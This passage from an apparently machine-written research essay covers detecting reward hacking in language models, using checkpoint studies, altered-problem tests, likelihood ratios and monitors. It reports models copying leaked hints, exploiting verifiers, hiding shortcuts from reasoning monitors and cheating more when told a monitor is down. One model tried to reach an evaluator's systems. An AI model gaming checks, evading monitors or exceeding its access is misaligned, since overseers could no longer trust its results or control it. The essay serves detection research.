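| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
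|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last is impossible. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap.

The early estimates failed because the openings led the model to plan an exploit, while most early exploits involved no visible plan. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", but by checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 16.7%. The children also used the direct method before they reported it, though the similarity may be superficial. EleutherAI thinks the early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce a program that passed.

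The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later exceeded a rate of 10% from those that did not. However, there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models trained on unrelated material. EleutherAI acknowledges that telling these cases apart is much easier than predicting which shortcut will emerge in a single RLVR run.

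### What a microgenetic study of a model would need

The closest existing design is probably in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model has moments of insight, when it writes something like "wait" and changes its approach. They saved 20 checkpoints of a small Qwen2.5 model during reinforcement learning and had each one answer the same 500 maths problems eight times at each of four levels of randomness, which produced 320,000 traces for maths alone.

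Such changes appeared in only 2.6% of the maths traces, and those traces were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. The changes didn't become more helpful during training. A model may change its approach mainly when it is already failing, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that changing did harm. The study also covered changes within a trace, whereas a child's discovery appears as a difference in strategy between one problem and the next. To find such differences in a model, researchers would have to classify the strategy behind every answer and compare checkpoints.

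The checkpoints need to be close together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to choose between its two strategies in about 40 training steps, so saving checkpoints every 50 steps, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did, could have missed the whole transition.

The diagnostic problems should stay the same throughout training and never appear in the training data. If a leak is suspected, each problem could have three versions: one that leaks the right answer, one that leaks a wrong answer and one with no leak. If accuracy rises only on the first version and the model gives the leaked answer more often on the second, it is learning to copy. If accuracy rises equally on all three, it is learning to solve the problems.

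Researchers also need many answers to each item from every checkpoint. They need 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that the model uses 5% of the time, and about 3,000 if the model uses it 0.1% of the time. Siegler and Jenkins had one answer from each child to each problem, and the child might have changed by the next problem.

Researchers can test a checkpoint as often as they like without changing it. They can also resume training from the checkpoint just before a shortcut appeared, using a different verifier or different problems. Siegler and Jenkins could not rerun a child's learning to see whether she would have discovered counting on without the problem 24 + 3.

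## Combining the evidence on a single answer

Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer usually can't retrain the model that gave it, but can combine several kinds of evidence. Siegler and Stern did this when they classified trials by the child's solution time, visible behaviour and report. Suppose a maths problem is labelled "Problem 24" and the model correctly answers 24. The observer wants to know whether the model copied the label.

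### A protocol for one answer

The observer first saves the prompt, the trace and the answer. Before altering the problem, she writes down which shortcuts she suspects and what each would produce on the altered version. If she waits until she has seen the results, she can nearly always find a shortcut that looks suspicious.

She then records when the model commits to its answer. She cuts copies of the trace at several points, including before the first word, and forces an answer at each, as in TRACE and CONFLENS. Each cut requires generating several more answers, so Shen and colleagues suggest starting with a few early points and adding later ones only if the result is unclear. They also advise comparing the timing with a baseline, such as when the model commits on the same problem without the suspected hint. An answer available after 10% of the trace is weak evidence of a shortcut if the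 model always settles that early on similar problems.

Next she tests the answer on altered versions of the problem. If the output contains a method, such as a rule or a program, she can apply that same output to an altered version, as Isomorphic Perturbation Testing does. If the output is only a number, she needs to run the model several times on both the original and the altered versions to allow for chance failures. In the example, she could change the label to "Problem 31" and see whether the model now answers 31.

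Finally, someone who doesn't know the other results should read the trace, because a reader who already suspects copying may mistake an ordinary sentence for evidence of it.

| Commits | Altered versions | Mentions the shortcut | Most likely reading | Chief rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Survives | No | Knows the answer or has a quick, sound method | A shortcut that the alterations left intact |
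| Early | Survives | Yes | Can solve the problem but used the hint this time | Knew the answer and only remarked on the hint |
| Early | Fails | No | Unreported shortcut | Sound method, but the altered version is harder |
| Early | Fails | Yes | Openly used shortcut | Remarked on the hint, then failed the new version by chance |
| Late | Survives | No | Solved by reasoning | A slow shortcut that the alterations left intact |
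| Late | Survives | Yes | Solved by reasoning and noticed the hint | Uses the hint only when its own result is doubtful |
| Late | Fails | No | Chance failure, or mistakes that happened to cancel out | Shortcut used after an attempt to solve the problem |
| Late | Fails | Yes | Tried to solve the problem, then used the shortcut | Solved the original but gave way to the new hint |

The rows where the model commits late need particular care. In four of Shen and colleagues' 50 hinted problems, the model answered incorrectly even though the correct answer was in its prompt. It typically committed to an answer only at the very end of these traces, so they looked like ordinary reasoning.

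### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The table gives the most likely reading but not how likely it is. For that, the observer needs to know how much more often each piece of evidence appears with a shortcut than without one:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | shortcut) / P(evidence | no shortcut)

A ratio above 1 makes a shortcut more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. To combine ratios, she writes her starting probability as odds, so that 5% becomes 1 to 19, or 1/19. Then

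odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

and the probability is odds / (1 + odds).

Likelihood ratios can be calculated from published error rates. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on records of AI agents' work. It caught 83% of the cases of reward hacking and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, so a flag is about 17 times as likely in a case of reward hacking as in another case (0.83 / 0.05). A language model judging from the same information caught 71% at the same rate of false alarms, a ratio of about 14. If 5% of cases involve reward hacking, a flag from the trained detector raises the probability of reward hacking to only 47%, because the false alarms come from a group 19 times as large.

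The following invented figures are for the answer of 24. Here a silent trace is one that never mentions the label.

| Evidence | If shortcut | If no shortcut | Ratio | Probability of a shortcut so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 5% |
| Early commitment | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| Failure on altered problems | 80% | 8% | 10 | 76% |
| Silent trace | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 79% |

The three ratios multiply to 72, so the final odds are 72 to 19, a probability of about 79%. If the model had passed the altered versions, the second ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.92, or 0.22. The final probability would then have been about 8%, and early commitment would have been little cause for concern.

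The silent trace counts slightly towards a shortcut only because the example assumes that a quarter of honest solvers mention the label, perhaps to note that it matches their result. If honest solvers never mention it, silence can only count against a shortcut, and it does so more strongly the more often the model mentions the shortcuts it takes. Turpin and colleagues' model without training to acknowledge hints acknowledged 11% of those it followed, which would give silence a ratio of 0.89. The model they had trained to acknowledge hints did so 94% of the time, which would give a ratio of 0.06 and make silence strong evidence that the model solved the problem honestly.

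A stronger monitor helps only if the reasoning trace contains evidence of the shortcut. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the monitors' biggest failures were missed shortcuts. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On a task where the traces rarely discussed the bias that earned the reward, the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weaker one.

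The starting probability that an answer came from a shortcut can matter more than any of the tests. On the hardest train tasks that Helff and colleagues set, about 96% of the GPT-5 nano outputs that passed the weak verifier were shortcuts, compared with less than 1% of those from GPT-5. A starting probability of 5% would therefore be far too low for GPT-5 nano and much too high for GPT-5.

When a task is impossible, any success is enough evidence on its own that the model used a shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

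### When two measures count the same evidence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Among shortcuts, early answers must fail on altered problems as often as late ones do, and the same must hold among honest answers. If early commitment and failure measure the same thing, the observer should count only one of them. Keeping the ratios of 10 and 1.2 gives odds of 12 to 19, which lowers the probability of a shortcut from about 79% to 39%.

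The truth may lie in between. The model answers early on problems it finds very easy, and almost any alteration makes such problems harder, so even honest early answers may fail unusually often. Suppose that 40% of honest early answers fail, compared with only 8% of all honest answers. If 80% of early answers from shortcuts fail, then the failure of an early answer multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 0.80 / 0.40 = 2. The final odds are (6 × 2 × 1.2) to 19, or a probability of 43%.

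Independence is also doubtful because of how researchers label their cases. Zhang and colleagues label responses to hinted problems by removing the hint, so their accuracy figures for early commitment measure how well it predicts failure on that test. An observer who has already run the test on an answer doesn't need the timing of commitment to predict the result.

A small experiment from 2026 shows that two measures can overlap completely. A researcher trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, using a verifier that also accepted the result of treating every minus as a plus. The model never found this flaw by itself. The researcher then lengthened the sums, put the wrong but accepted number in the prompt as a "previous attempt", and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying every time and its true accuracy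 had fallen from 64% to zero.

The researcher next trained an activation probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activity, to tell copied answers from honest ones. It separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every copy. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because turning minuses into pluses makes the result larger. The probe therefore added almost no information beyond the output, and multiplying its ratio by the ratio for the matching number would have counted the same fact twice.

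A probe might be more useful if a false derivation hid the model's copying. The researcher tried to produce this behavior by rewarding only answers with at least four lines of working, but the model learned to do the sums properly instead. This was one very small model on one task, and Wang and colleagues' models did learn to write derivations around copied answers.

Other probes also depend on text that a reader could see. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed text that revealed the target behaviour, such as parts of the prompt or the trace. The probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

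The safest way to handle dependence between the three signs is to estimate one ratio for the whole pattern, by counting how many known shortcuts and how many known honest answers are early, are silent and fail on altered versions. This takes a lot of data because few honest answers show all three signs. In the example, only 0.6% would if the signs were independent.

### Where the error rates come from

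Researchers can measure error rates only on answers whose strategy they already know, so they usually plant a loophole. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, each programming problem came with a hint explaining how to carry out one kind of exploit. Two verifiers then judged the resulting program, the first vulnerable only to that exploit and the second secure. A program that passes the first and fails the second is a known shortcut.

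A monitor's error rates, and so the strength of its evidence, also depend on what counts as a shortcut. *hacktrace* (2026) separates attempts at a shortcut from successful exploits, which pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed, and also writes 900 honest programs. A monitor flags 36 of the successes, 24 of the failed attempts and 9 of the honest programs. If every attempt counts as a shortcut, the monitor catches 60% of shortcuts and falsely flags 1% of the other programs, so a shortcut is 60 times as likely to be flagged as another program. If only successes count, the monitor catches 90%, but the 24 flagged failures become false alarms and the ratio falls to about 26.

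Detection rates measured on one planted shortcut may not hold even for another planted shortcut. With Qwen2.5, Zhang and colleagues' entropy method had an AUROC of 0.904 for the faulty maths verifier but only 0.637 for the professor's hint on code problems. They also had GPT-4o read a Qwen3 model's traces for code problems. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.586 for the professor's hint and 0.215 when the solution appeared at the start of the prompt without comment.

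The choice of tasks also affects the share of shortcuts a monitor catches. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared how well several monitors caught shortcuts by GPT-OSS-20b and by models trained to have a particular character. On one set of impossible software tasks, the monitors caught a different share of shortcuts from GPT-OSS-20b than from the character-trained models. But on the 70 tasks where every model took shortcuts, each monitor caught about the same share from both, so most of the difference came from which tasks the models had cheated on.

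Natural shortcuts, which models find without anyone planting them, may differ even more. They may take longer to find, as listing the trains did, or be harder to put into words. Models trained on planted loopholes may also be unusually easy to expose. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to copy largely lost its ability to solve the problems, so it failed when the hint was removed. A more capable model might copy the hint when it is there but still solve half of the problems without it, which would cut the ratio of 10 in the example to 5.

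Researchers can calibrate their methods on natural shortcuts, but they have to find those shortcuts first. AISI estimated its cheating monitor's miss rate by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor may overlook the same shortcuts that people do, so the true miss rate could be higher. AISI treats the amount of cheating its monitor detects as a lower bound.

Error rates also go out of date. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models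 tested before it. As models improve in this way, more of their honest answers will be available early. If that share rose from 10% to 40% in the example, the ratio for early commitment would fall from 6 to 1.5.

### When a test changes the behaviour

Reactivity works differently in models than in children. Tests on a copy of the model can't change its original answer, but each test is a new input, and the model's response to it may reveal little about that answer.

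Cutting off a trace mid-calculation and immediately demanding the answer gives the model an unusual input. The model may guess or repeat the most prominent number in the prompt. If that number is the label 24, a model that was solving the problem could look as if it had copied the label. The observer can check for this by changing the label to 31. If the model then answers 31 when interrupted but 24 when allowed to finish, the interruption probably caused the early answer.

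Altered prompts can also look like tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it is a reason not to assume that it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

In Anthropic's audit of the model, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction.

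*Propensities Please* (2026) measured how a model's use of shortcuts changed when it was told that its monitor was down. The researchers told DeepSeek V3.1 to maximise its score on coding tasks, and a monitor would fail the model if it caught a violation of the specification. When told in its prompt that the monitor was active, the model took no shortcuts in 100 attempts. When told of an outage, it took them in 16% of attempts, but never in responses that expressed doubt about the outage. Someone who had seen only the attempts with the monitor active would have had no reason to suspect the model of taking shortcuts. These figures don't estimate how often the model cheats in ordinary use, because the researchers had told it to pursue the score.

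Monitoring can change a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote markedly less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. A shorter trace gives a reader less evidence, and it also changes any timing measure based on the fraction of the trace.

If a model stops copying when it detects signs of a test, a pass is much weaker evidence against a shortcut. Suppose this lowers the share of shortcuts that fail on altered problems from 80% to 40%, while honest answers still fail 8% of the time. A failure is still fairly strong evidence of a shortcut, with a ratio of 5 (0.40 / 0.08). But the ratio for a pass rises from 0.22 to 0.65 (0.60 / 0.92), so a pass lowers the odds of a shortcut by only about a third.

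The observer can reduce this risk by making her changes to the prompt look ordinary. If she changes "Problem 24" to "Problem 31", the prompt could still come from a textbook, but a professor's confident endorsement of an obviously wrong answer may look like a trap.
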